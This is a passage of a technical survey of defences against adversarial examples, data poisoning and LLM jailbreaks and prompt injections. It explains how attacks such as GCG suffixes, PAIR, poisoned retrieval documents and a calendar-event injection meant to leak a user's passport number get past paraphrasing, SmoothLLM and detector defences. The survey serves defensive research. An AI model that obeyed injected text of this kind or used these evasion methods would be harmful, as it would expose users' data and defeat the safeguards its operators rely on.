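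Second neural networks used as detectors gave the least protection, unsurprisingly, since they are open to the same kind of attack as the classifier. The detector that read the classifier's hidden layers was of little use even against attackers who did not know about it. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, this detector would raise about 345 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its designers had reported near-perfect detection, but against weaker attacks.

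Knowing the detector's parameters made little difference to the attacker. Images built on the attacker's own copy of the retrained classifier fooled the defender's model 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector, and the average change to the images was only 4% larger.

Some detectors relied on an accidental feature of the dataset. One used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much a set of images varies along them and describes each image by its position along each direction. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large values in the last directions, where natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST but which attacks had raised slightly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and natural images showed no detectable difference. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector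 by changing the image only along the first directions.

The density detector compares an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and rejects the image if too few are close. On MNIST, attackers had to change images enough for people to begin to notice in order to evade it. On CIFAR-10, it failed even when the attacker did not adapt to it, because the adversarial image looked more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

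The dropout detector did best, but Carlini and Wagner eventually broke it. Their first attack used a merged model, with the disagreement between runs in place of D, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack was weak because disagreement depends on the classifier's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c kept the two goals in balance. They then optimised over the randomness, much as EOT does, using a set of fixed copies of the network with different neurons switched off. An image that every copy assigns to class t also produces little disagreement on new draws. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped at the first adaptive attack would have wrongly concluded that the detector mostly works.

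To evade the dropout detector on CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images by about five times the distance, though the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

The failure of ten detectors does not rule out a better one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that covers every detector, whatever signal it uses. The paper treats the classifier and detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either returns the correct label or rejects. Requiring a correct label for x excludes systems that reject everything.

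Tramèr builds from such a system a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector system on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. If the search finds another image x′ instead, x′ is at most ε from x, because x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The system is robust at that distance and did not reject x′, so its label for x′ is correct. The label from step 1 is correct for the same reason.

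In error-correcting codes, too, detection works at twice the distance of correction. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because two flips never turn one codeword into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, which rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean images that lie near a decision boundary.

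Tramèr's construction is too slow to be practical, because Step 2 searches a region of image space for an accepted image, which is an intractable optimisation problem with a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast robust detector existing without a fast robust classifier. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easier, but argues that the obstacle seems to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does worse on new ones. The constructed classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and it uses extra computation only when classifying. It would be a major discovery if this classifier far outperformed every known one.

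This gives a quick test for claims about detection. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Another paper claimed robust detection on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that distance can often submit a natural image of another digit, which no detector could reject without also rejecting ordinary inputs. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

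Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, a leading certified detector had 37% robust accuracy, and a leading certified classifier had 39% at half that distance. With the detector at 16 levels and the classifier at 8, the figures were 32% and 33%. Rejecting inputs can therefore at most double the distance a system withstands. A paper that reports a much larger gain has probably used a weak attack. The argument depends on a proper measure of distance, so it does not carry over directly to attacks such as stickers on an object, where the usual measure is the number of adjacent pixels changed.

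### Filters fitted to poisoned data

So far the attacker has taken the detector as given, but some attackers can also add examples to the data it learns from.

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples from a training set before a model learns from it. It is meant to stop data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples that make the model worse. The defender usually has no clean reference set, so the filter learns what is normal from the same mixed data it is supposed to clean.

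Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. Each discards the most anomalous 5% of every class, and they differ in how they measure anomaly:

- distance from the average position, or centroid, of the example's class;
- distance from that centroid along the line joining the centroids of the two classes (the slab filter);
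- the loss of a preliminary model trained on everything;
- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that fits most of the data, which is a reconstruction error;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Earlier poisoning attacks were designed without regard to filters, and they failed against these five filters. Koh and colleagues designed theirs to get past all five. They added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, which is about 124 emails for the Enron set. This raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron emails sorted into spam and non-spam, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

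The neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If an attacker puts six examples in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group lies from the other data. Clustering also helps against the subspace and loss filters, because a subspace fitted to the mixed data tends to tilt towards a cluster, and fitting many similar points lowers a preliminary model's total loss more than fitting one. Clustering does little to weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one per class and repeated as needed, can achieve whatever a more scattered attack can, provided that the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex.

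Centroids are harder to move. If an attacker adds 3% more points to a class, all at distance r from the centroid, the centroid shifts by at most 0.03/1.03 of r, or about 3%. Koh and colleagues treated the two centroid filters as constraints and searched for the most damaging examples that the filters would accept. On the Enron emails, updating the constraints as the poison moved the centroids added only a few percentage points of error compared with computing them once from clean data. At this level of poisoning, the centroid filters fail mainly because they accept harmful examples even when the attacker hasn't moved the centroids.

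Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had separated these two causes by comparing filters that use the true centroids with filters that estimate them from poisoned data. A real defender can use only the estimated version. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% when the filter used the true centroids, but the error reached 40% when the filter estimated them. On a set of dog and fish photographs, the error was at most 4% with the true centroids and reached 22% with estimated ones.

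With 30% poison, the calculation above gives a centroid shift of 23% of r. This is enough to matter because the slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids, and moving a centroid rotates that line. The attacker can then place points well outside the region that the original filter would have accepted. With 5% poison or less, the estimated filter still protected both image sets.

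Even a filter that used the true centroids did not protect the film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Fixing the filter in advance, out of the attacker's reach, would therefore not have stopped the attack. Those data have almost 90,000 features, one for each distinct word, and many are irrelevant to the label, so many harmful examples can pass the filter.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm without telling the attacker, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other filters. The classifiers were all linear. The text attacks chose word counts without having to form sentences, so a person reading the poisoned emails might well have noticed them.

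### Poisoning a detector gradually

Some detectors relearn what is normal at regular intervals, which lets an attacker proceed in small steps. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector monitors a backbone network, the high-capacity part of the internet that links regional hubs. It records the volume on every link, uses PCA to find the four directions in which normal traffic varies most, and raises an alarm when the current traffic lies too far from the subspace those directions span.

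The attacker controls one hub and plans to send a flood from it along one route. In the preceding week, they add junk traffic of varying volume to the same route. PCA chooses the directions with the most variance, so enough variation along the route rotates the subspace towards it. Suppose, in a simplified case, that normal traffic has variance 9 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and that the detector uses only one direction. It will use A, and a flood that moves traffic 6 units along B will lie 6 units from normal. If the attacker's junk raises the variance along B to 11, PCA will choose B, and the same flood will lie zero units from normal.

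Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a network with 12 hubs and 54 measured links, using 2,016 five-minute averages for each week. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. Adding an average of 4% more traffic along the poisoned route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The most effective attack added more junk traffic when the route was already busy, which requires the attacker to observe traffic at the hub they control.

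In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from one week to the next. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. Each refit used traffic that earlier poisoning had already distorted, so the attacker never needed a conspicuous jump in a single week. Using more than four directions did not help the defender.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence for the same detector. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing PCA with a more robust way of estimating the subspace made the detector resilient to this poisoning. The attacker can still add to the training data, but each addition has less effect on the result.

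How far gradual poisoning can go depends on how much of the data the attacker supplies. Consider a detector that accepts any point within distance r of a moving centre, and moves the centre a thousandth of the way towards each point it accepts. An attacker who supplies all the data can place every point at the edge. The centre then moves by r/1,000 each time, and after 5,000 points it has travelled 5r without the detector rejecting any. If the attacker supplies only 10% of the points, the other 90% pull the centre back. The two effects balance when the centre has moved about 0.11r, and on average it goes no further however long the attacker continues.

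That limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting normal points. If the shift makes it reject many of them, those points no longer pull the centre back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for such detectors when the attacker controls all the traffic, when the attacker controls only part of it, and when false alarms are capped. Poisoning is effective when the attacker faces no constraints, but suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult.

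Neural detectors are not necessarily easier to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked autoencoders that monitor industrial control systems and keep learning while in use. Poisoning them was possible, but harder than poisoning detectors in other fields.

A defender can also fit the filter to trusted data that the attacker cannot write to. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of such data could train the main model on it and would not need a filter. They leave open whether a small trusted set is enough, since a filter fitted to it may throw out unusual but legitimate examples. The defence also fails badly if an attacker gets examples into the trusted set, for instance by making them look normal and correctly labelled to the people who check it.

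## Paraphrasing and perturbing prompts

Defenders have tried to purify prompts as well as images. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) call a paraphraser the natural analogue of the generative models that purify images by rebuilding them.

These defences were a response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG takes a request that a model would normally refuse and appends apparent gibberish, known as an adversarial suffix. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GCG uses a model's gradients to find candidate replacements for single tokens in the suffix, tries many of them, and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. Jain and colleagues ran 500 search steps to produce each 20-token suffix.

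That search does not select for suffixes that still work after small changes, and most do not. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. The unchanged suffixes had succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two openly available models.

### Ways to break a suffix

A paraphraser is a second language model that rewords the prompt before the main model reads it. It can restate the meaning of a request, but the gibberish has no meaning to restate, so the paraphraser should drop or garble it.

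Retokenisation divides the same text into different tokens. A tokeniser normally builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces in a fixed order. If it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models can usually handle this because misspelled and split words are common enough in training data, but an attacker's suffix tuned to one exact sequence of tokens may stop working.

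SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, replacing existing ones, or overwriting a continuous stretch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because it is unknown whether the prompt contains an adversarial suffix or where one would begin. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with the majority.

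All these methods assume that the rewriting will not preserve the attacker's wording. In the notation used earlier, g may return many different texts, but the designer expects that an attacker cannot get it to return one in B, the set of inputs on which the model fails.

### The first tests

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the prompts and measured how often GCG succeeded against three small open models. The first column of figures gives the success rate of the same harmful requests without a suffix.

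| Model | No suffix | GCG suffix, no defence | GCG suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, and the remaining harmful answers were ones the models would have given without it. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, so the paraphraser had little effect to remove. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below that baseline because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned an apology, which then became Alpaca's input. An attack therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the main model's.

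Paraphrasing also lowered performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that this was partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

Retokenisation was less effective. With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B. Vicuna also answered 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse normally tokenised requests and carries over poorly to requests tokenised in unusual ways. If so, a rewriter can move a plain request into B without an attacker's help.

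They tried to adapt to retokenisation by building the suffix from single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the tokeniser nothing to split. On Vicuna and Guanaco, this worked no better than the original attack. But such suffixes succeeded only 7% of the time on Vicuna even with normal tokenisation, so their failure against the defence is weak evidence of how a stronger attack would do.

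Jain and colleagues' adaptive test of paraphrasing was more informative. The attacker first finds a text that breaks the main model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser output that text. With full access to a paraphraser based on Llama 2, they found an input for which it returned all ten tokens of an adversarial string intact. They demonstrated this on one string and gave no success rate for the whole pipeline, but the result disproves the assumption that a paraphraser cannot output gibberish that works as an attack.

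They thought the same attack would be much harder if the paraphraser and its instructions were hidden. They argued that this grey-box case is the one to study, because commercial developers keep their models' parameters secret, and anyone who has an open model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing and so doesn't need a jailbreak. That argument is reasonable for jailbreaks but does not extend to prompt injection, where the victim runs the model, so the attacker cannot retrain it even if its parameters are public.

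### SmoothLLM's certificate

Robey and colleagues gave SmoothLLM a mathematical guarantee, which rests on a property they call k-instability. A suffix is k-unstable if it works as written and fails whenever k or more of its characters change. Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, so the probability that at least half of them fail, and the defence therefore succeeds, is

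P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

For a k-unstable suffix, α is the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix and alter it. The prompts that Robey and colleagues made for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, α is about 99%, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack almost every time. If k is 12, α is only about 9%, and the same vote stops the attack roughly once in a thousand attempts. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so extra copies help the attacker when the suffix usually survives the changes.

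The number k describes the suffix, which the attacker chooses. The formula therefore gives the protection against an attack of known fragility, but it doesn't limit how sturdy an attack can be. Robey and colleagues present k-instability as a simplifying assumption supported by the GCG suffixes they measured, but the search that produced those suffixes did not reward sturdiness.

Even those suffixes don't quite fit the definition of k-instability. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters were changed, and never dropped abruptly to zero. For one model and type of change, the curve they fitted still gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes. They replace k-instability with a weaker condition, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed, and derive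 a new guarantee from it.

The guarantee is more realistic, but ε comes from average success rates on existing attacks. An average of 10% could mean that every suffix still works after 10% of random changes, in which case a vote over ten copies stops nearly everything. It could also mean that 10% of suffixes still work after almost any change, and the vote would let those through. An attacker who can test suffixes in advance will keep the ones that still work after most changes, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random copies.

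Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG. Random character changes have no usable gradient, so they attacked a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and transferred the resulting suffixes to the real defence. These were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. A differentiable stand-in had misled attackers of PixelDefend in the same way, and a better attack later broke that defence. GCG already chooses between candidate suffixes by trying them on the model, so it could try each one on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and keep those that work best on average. The published test does not show how well this would work.

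SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 queries per prompt, while GCG needs about 256,000 to produce one suffix. With just two copies of each prompt and 10% of characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The defender's advantage is smaller than the query counts suggest, because an attacker can reuse a suffix that works, while the operator must run the extra copies on every prompt, including harmless ones.

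### Wording and meaning

A GCG suffix depends on exact tokens, but other jailbreaks work through their meaning, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A faithful paraphraser has to preserve both the scene and the request because it treats both as part of what the user wants, so more faithful paraphrasing lets such attacks through more reliably.

One automated attack of this kind is PAIR, in which a second language model writes a prompt in ordinary language, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, but it only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut PAIR's by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports the same difference between the two types of attack and adds that character changes reduce normal performance too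 much for the protection they give. It proposes rewriting the copies in ways that preserve their meaning. This should reduce the loss of normal performance, but it also preserves the meaning that attacks like PAIR rely on.

The distinction isn't clean, as PAIR's partial losses suggest. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence made up of several checks, provides some evidence that wording matters even in jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Its first check compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks. To evade it, the evaluators had a language model substitute synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, until each prompt no longer resembled anything in the collection. The first check missed 232 of the reworded prompts, but only 20 of the 1,440, or 1.4%, succeeded against the whole system, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

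Rewording apparently weakened many prompts, and a defender's paraphraser might do the same. But the substitutions were designed only to get past the first check. An attacker who kept the rewordings that worked against the whole system would have had a better chance, so 1.4% is probably too low an estimate of what rewording can achieve.

### The Purple Problem

When a jailbreak succeeds, it can be hard to tell whether the defence failed to stop a bad answer or had a poor definition of "bad". Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the second possibility by defining an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

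They generated 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and set 285 aside for testing. They then trained three models of about seven billion parameters to avoid the word, and all three answered every test question without it. On top of this training, they added one of three input defences: paraphrasing by ChatGPT, four examples of the model declining to answer placed before each question, or a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability.

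The table gives attack success rates, first for GCG suffixes made without regard to the input defence and then for the best adaptive attack.

| Input defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0% → 89.8% | 0% → 62.5% | 0.4% → 82.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 100% → 100% | 0% → 93.3% | 98.2% → 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% → 100% | 0% → 93.3% | 0% → 75.8% |

The attacker cannot change the four fixed examples of refusals. These examples stopped the original suffixes on Vicuna, but when Kim and colleagues ran the search again with the examples in place, they found new suffixes that worked.

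Paraphrasing failed for a different reason. The paraphraser was itself a language model that follows instructions, and Kim and colleagues wrote their inputs so that it would pass the suffix through unchanged. They didn't need to run a search against the paraphraser or know its parameters, which OpenAI kept secret. Jain and colleagues had expected a hidden paraphraser to be hard to control because they pictured the attacker optimising gibberish against it. Plain language was enough, which makes the paraphraser itself a target for prompt injection.

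The result is limited evidence about harmful requests. A question about colours should not trigger a refusal from ChatGPT, so this attack avoided the refusals that lowered Alpaca's rate in the earlier tests. Kim and colleagues also had white-box access to the main models when making the suffixes. In most other respects the test favoured the defender, who knew exactly what to prevent and did not have to keep the model useful.

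A few lines of code that search the finished answer for "purple" would solve the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, adjusting its strategy to the replies. Of nine defence configurations, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code that checked answers before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Both tests suit such a filter unusually well, because code can recognise a banned word or a known secret more easily than dangerous advice, which can be worded in many ways.

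### Paraphrasing what a model retrieves

For prompt injection, the paraphraser rewrites the data that a model retrieves, such as an email, but not the user's request. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested this at Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.0 without the public product's other safeguards. In their test, the attacker hides text in a calendar event and shares the event with the user. When the user asks for a summary, the hidden text is meant to make the model write the user's passport number, mentioned earlier in the conversation, into the event's description, where the attacker can read it.

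Three automated methods generated the hidden text. Beam Search produces a suffix of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce and revise ordinary sentences. The static attacks in the table come from running these methods against the undefended model, and the adaptive attacks come from running them with the paraphraser in place.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing, static attack | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
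|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

The two extremes are consistent with the idea that paraphrasing changes a prompt's wording but keeps its meaning. Paraphrasing destroys most random-looking suffixes, but a hidden instruction written in clear prose stays clear. TAP needed 1,080 queries to find text that survived paraphrasing 95.2% of the time. An operator who had tested only Beam Search would have concluded that paraphrasing works.

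For Beam Search and Actor Critic, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like the obfuscated gradients of image purifiers. Because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on static text, the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk, 17.6% for Beam Search and 53.0% for Actor Critic.

Results from one model may not hold for its successor. In earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used emails instead of calendar events, paraphrasing cut Actor Critic's success rate from 97.6% to 1%, Beam Search's from 84.4% to zero and TAP's from 82.4% to 40%. Shi and colleagues rated paraphrasing effective in those tests, with no loss in summary quality. Some of the difference from Gemini 2.0 comes from the change of scenario. Shi and colleagues also observe that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack,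 and such a model might recover an instruction from a loose paraphrase when its predecessor would have missed it.

A system can also paraphrase the user's query. Many assistants search a collection for the documents whose embeddings, or numerical representations, are most similar to the query's. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, show how an attacker can plant a single document that ranks among the top five results for a chosen query. They prepend about ten tokens to the document, finding those tokens by repeated sampling through the embedding provider's public interface for as little as $0.21 per chosen query. If the system rewords the query before searching, the planted document might no longer match.

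This paraphraser never reads the attacker's text, so the attacker cannot influence it, but it still gives little protection. Rewording the queries lowered the share of planted documents that reached the top five by less than 10% on most of the datasets. When Chang and colleagues optimised the tokens against several paraphrases at once, which applies expectation over transformation to rewordings, the attack recovered fully and in some cases did better than before. A paraphrase has to stay close in meaning to the original query, or the user would get the wrong documents, and embeddings roughly measure closeness in meaning.

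AI agents reword queries, sometimes drastically, even when this isn't meant as a defence. In Chang and colleagues' tests on an archive of company emails, the rewording weakened a simple attack that copied the user's query into the planted email. In one task with GPT-4o as the agent, that email reached the top five results only 56% of the time, while the email with optimised tokens did so every time.

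Attackers can also paraphrase injections to get them past detectors. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites injections repeatedly until they evade the defence in place. If the defender retrains a detector on the rewritten injections, the benchmark repeats the process against the new detector. The strongest systems in its tests restricted where the inputs to each of the agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

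### How much a rewriter can change

Rewriting a prompt only slightly leaves most attacks working, but the request starts to get lost as the changes grow. In SmoothLLM, this trade-off depends on the percentage of characters altered. With 5% altered in each of 20 copies of the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. At high percentages, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some automated judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak because it is not a refusal, so altering more characters could make the defence appear weaker.

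In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rewriters on commands to a simulated robot. Their attack changes a few characters of a command without changing how it reads. For example, the command still reads as an instruction to put a bowl on the stove, but the robot puts the bowl on a plate. The rewriters cleaned up the commands in different ways before the robot's model read them.

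| Rewriter | Normal performance kept | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Standardising character encoding | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Tidying spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Removing punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correcting spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replacing the command with the nearest task on a validated list | 94.2% | 7.4% |

Each step down the table gives more protection but loses some performance. An attacker who searched for commands that survive a particular clean-up would probably do better against the milder clean-ups, much as Chang and colleagues did against paraphrased queries.

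Unlike the others, the last rewriter picks its outputs from a short list that the designer wrote. The reachable set is at most that list, so the designer can test the robot on every member of it. An attacker can still try to get the wrong task selected, and a legitimate task may be harmful at the wrong moment, but misspellings and gibberish never reach the robot's model. However, the robot can do only what is on the list. That may be acceptable for a machine with a few dozen jobs, but a general assistant has to accept requests that nobody wrote down in advance.

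## Reconstructing the request from the model's response

In Wang and colleagues' backtranslation defence, a second model infers the request from the main model's answer, whereas paraphrasers and SmoothLLM change the attacker's text. If the main model refuses the inferred request, the system withholds the answer. A jailbreak can disguise a request, but the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains what they wanted, so it should reveal the request.

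In one example, the underlying request was for a plan to steal from a charity. PAIR turned it into a story about a heist, and GPT-3.5 answered. GPT-3.5 also answered the paraphrased prompt, which kept the story. The second model, given only the answer, inferred a plain request to steal from a high-value target, which GPT-3.5 refused.

### The algorithm

Call the main model M and the backtranslation model B. For a prompt S, the defence works as follows:

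1. M answers S with O. If O is a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message.
2. B reads O, but not S, and infers a request S′ that could have led to it.
3. The system computes how probable O would be as M's answer to S′. If O fits S′ badly, the system releases O.
4. Otherwise, M answers S′ with O′. If O′ is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. If not, the system releases O.

The user never sees S′ or O′. When several requests could explain an answer, B's instructions tell it to choose the most harmful one. Every refusal has the same wording, to give an attacker as little information as possible.

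The defence needs no new training because it uses M's existing tendency to refuse as a classifier. It therefore works only if M already refuses plainly worded harmful requests.

Step 3 is a likelihood filter. It averages the log-probability of the first N tokens of the answer:

l = (1/N) · Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to N

Wang and colleagues set N to 150 and released the answer if l was below −2.0. With natural logarithms, that threshold corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of 13.5% per token. Suppose the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 given S′. Their logarithms average −1.77, which is above the threshold, so the system goes on to test S′. If the last probability were 0.01, the average would be −2.30 and the system would release the answer without testing S′.

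The filter is meant to keep the defense from blocking a harmless prompt when B wrongly reconstructs it as one that sounds harmful. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary prompts whose answers GPT-4 rates out of 10, undefended Vicuna-13B scored 6.80. Backtranslation lowered the score to 6.34 with the filter and 6.11 without it. Wang and colleagues used the filter only on open models, because it requires probabilities that they did not have for GPT-3.5.

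The system detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not ethical". It also searches for the word "illegal", so a harmless answer about parking law could count as a refusal.

Backtranslation roughly doubled the time Vicuna took on ordinary prompts, from 42 to 87 seconds. Generating only the first 20 tokens of O′, usually enough to show whether it is a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds. Defence success against GCG fell only from 98% to 96%.

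### What the attacker still controls

Wang and colleagues expect S′ to be easier to refuse than S because it is "not directly manipulated by the attacker". The attacker's indirect influence remains, since

S′ = B(M(S))

The extra steps do remove anything in S that leaves no trace in O. An adversarial suffix or long role-play instructions never reach B, and they don't reach M through S′. The attacker also has less freedom over O than over S. A jailbreak prompt can be any text that works, including gibberish, but O must contain the harmful content for the attack to succeed. An attacker who makes O look innocent enough to mislead B may also make it useless.

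The pipeline fails if M(S) is harmful, the system does not mistake it for a refusal, and at least one of these things happens:

- B infers a harmless request, and M answers it.
- B infers the harmful request, but M answers that too.
- M declines S′ in words that the refusal check does not recognise.
- O fits S′ so badly that the filter releases it.

B is also a language model that follows instructions, and an attacker can ask M to include particular text in its answer. Kim and colleagues steered a paraphraser with plain-language instructions, and an attacker might steer B the same way by getting M to repeat such instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this separately.

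### Attacks that ignore the defence

Wang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and three target models: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo. In the main tests, B was always Vicuna-13B. A GPT-4 judge rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 10, and any rating below 10, even a 9, counted as a successful defence. This probably makes all the defences look somewhat better than they are.

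They compared backtranslation with paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and response checking. In response checking, the target model rates how harmful its own answer is, and the system withholds answers with high ratings. The table gives defence success rates against attacks prepared without regard to the defence. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAP rewrites requests using persuasion techniques.

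| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response checking | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 92% | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| GCG | Llama-2-13B | 66% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2-13B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
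| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 64% | 72% | 96% | 98% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 70% |

(The PAP row uses a stricter judge, which counted any rating above 1 out of 5 as a jailbreak.)

Backtranslation's advantage is largest for AutoDAN on Vicuna. AutoDAN's prompts are long instructions to play a character without restrictions. In the example Wang and colleagues give, the paraphraser preserved those instructions almost point by point because they are meaningful text. B receives only the model's response to the prompt, so most of the role-play framing is gone.

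### An attacker who can see the defended system

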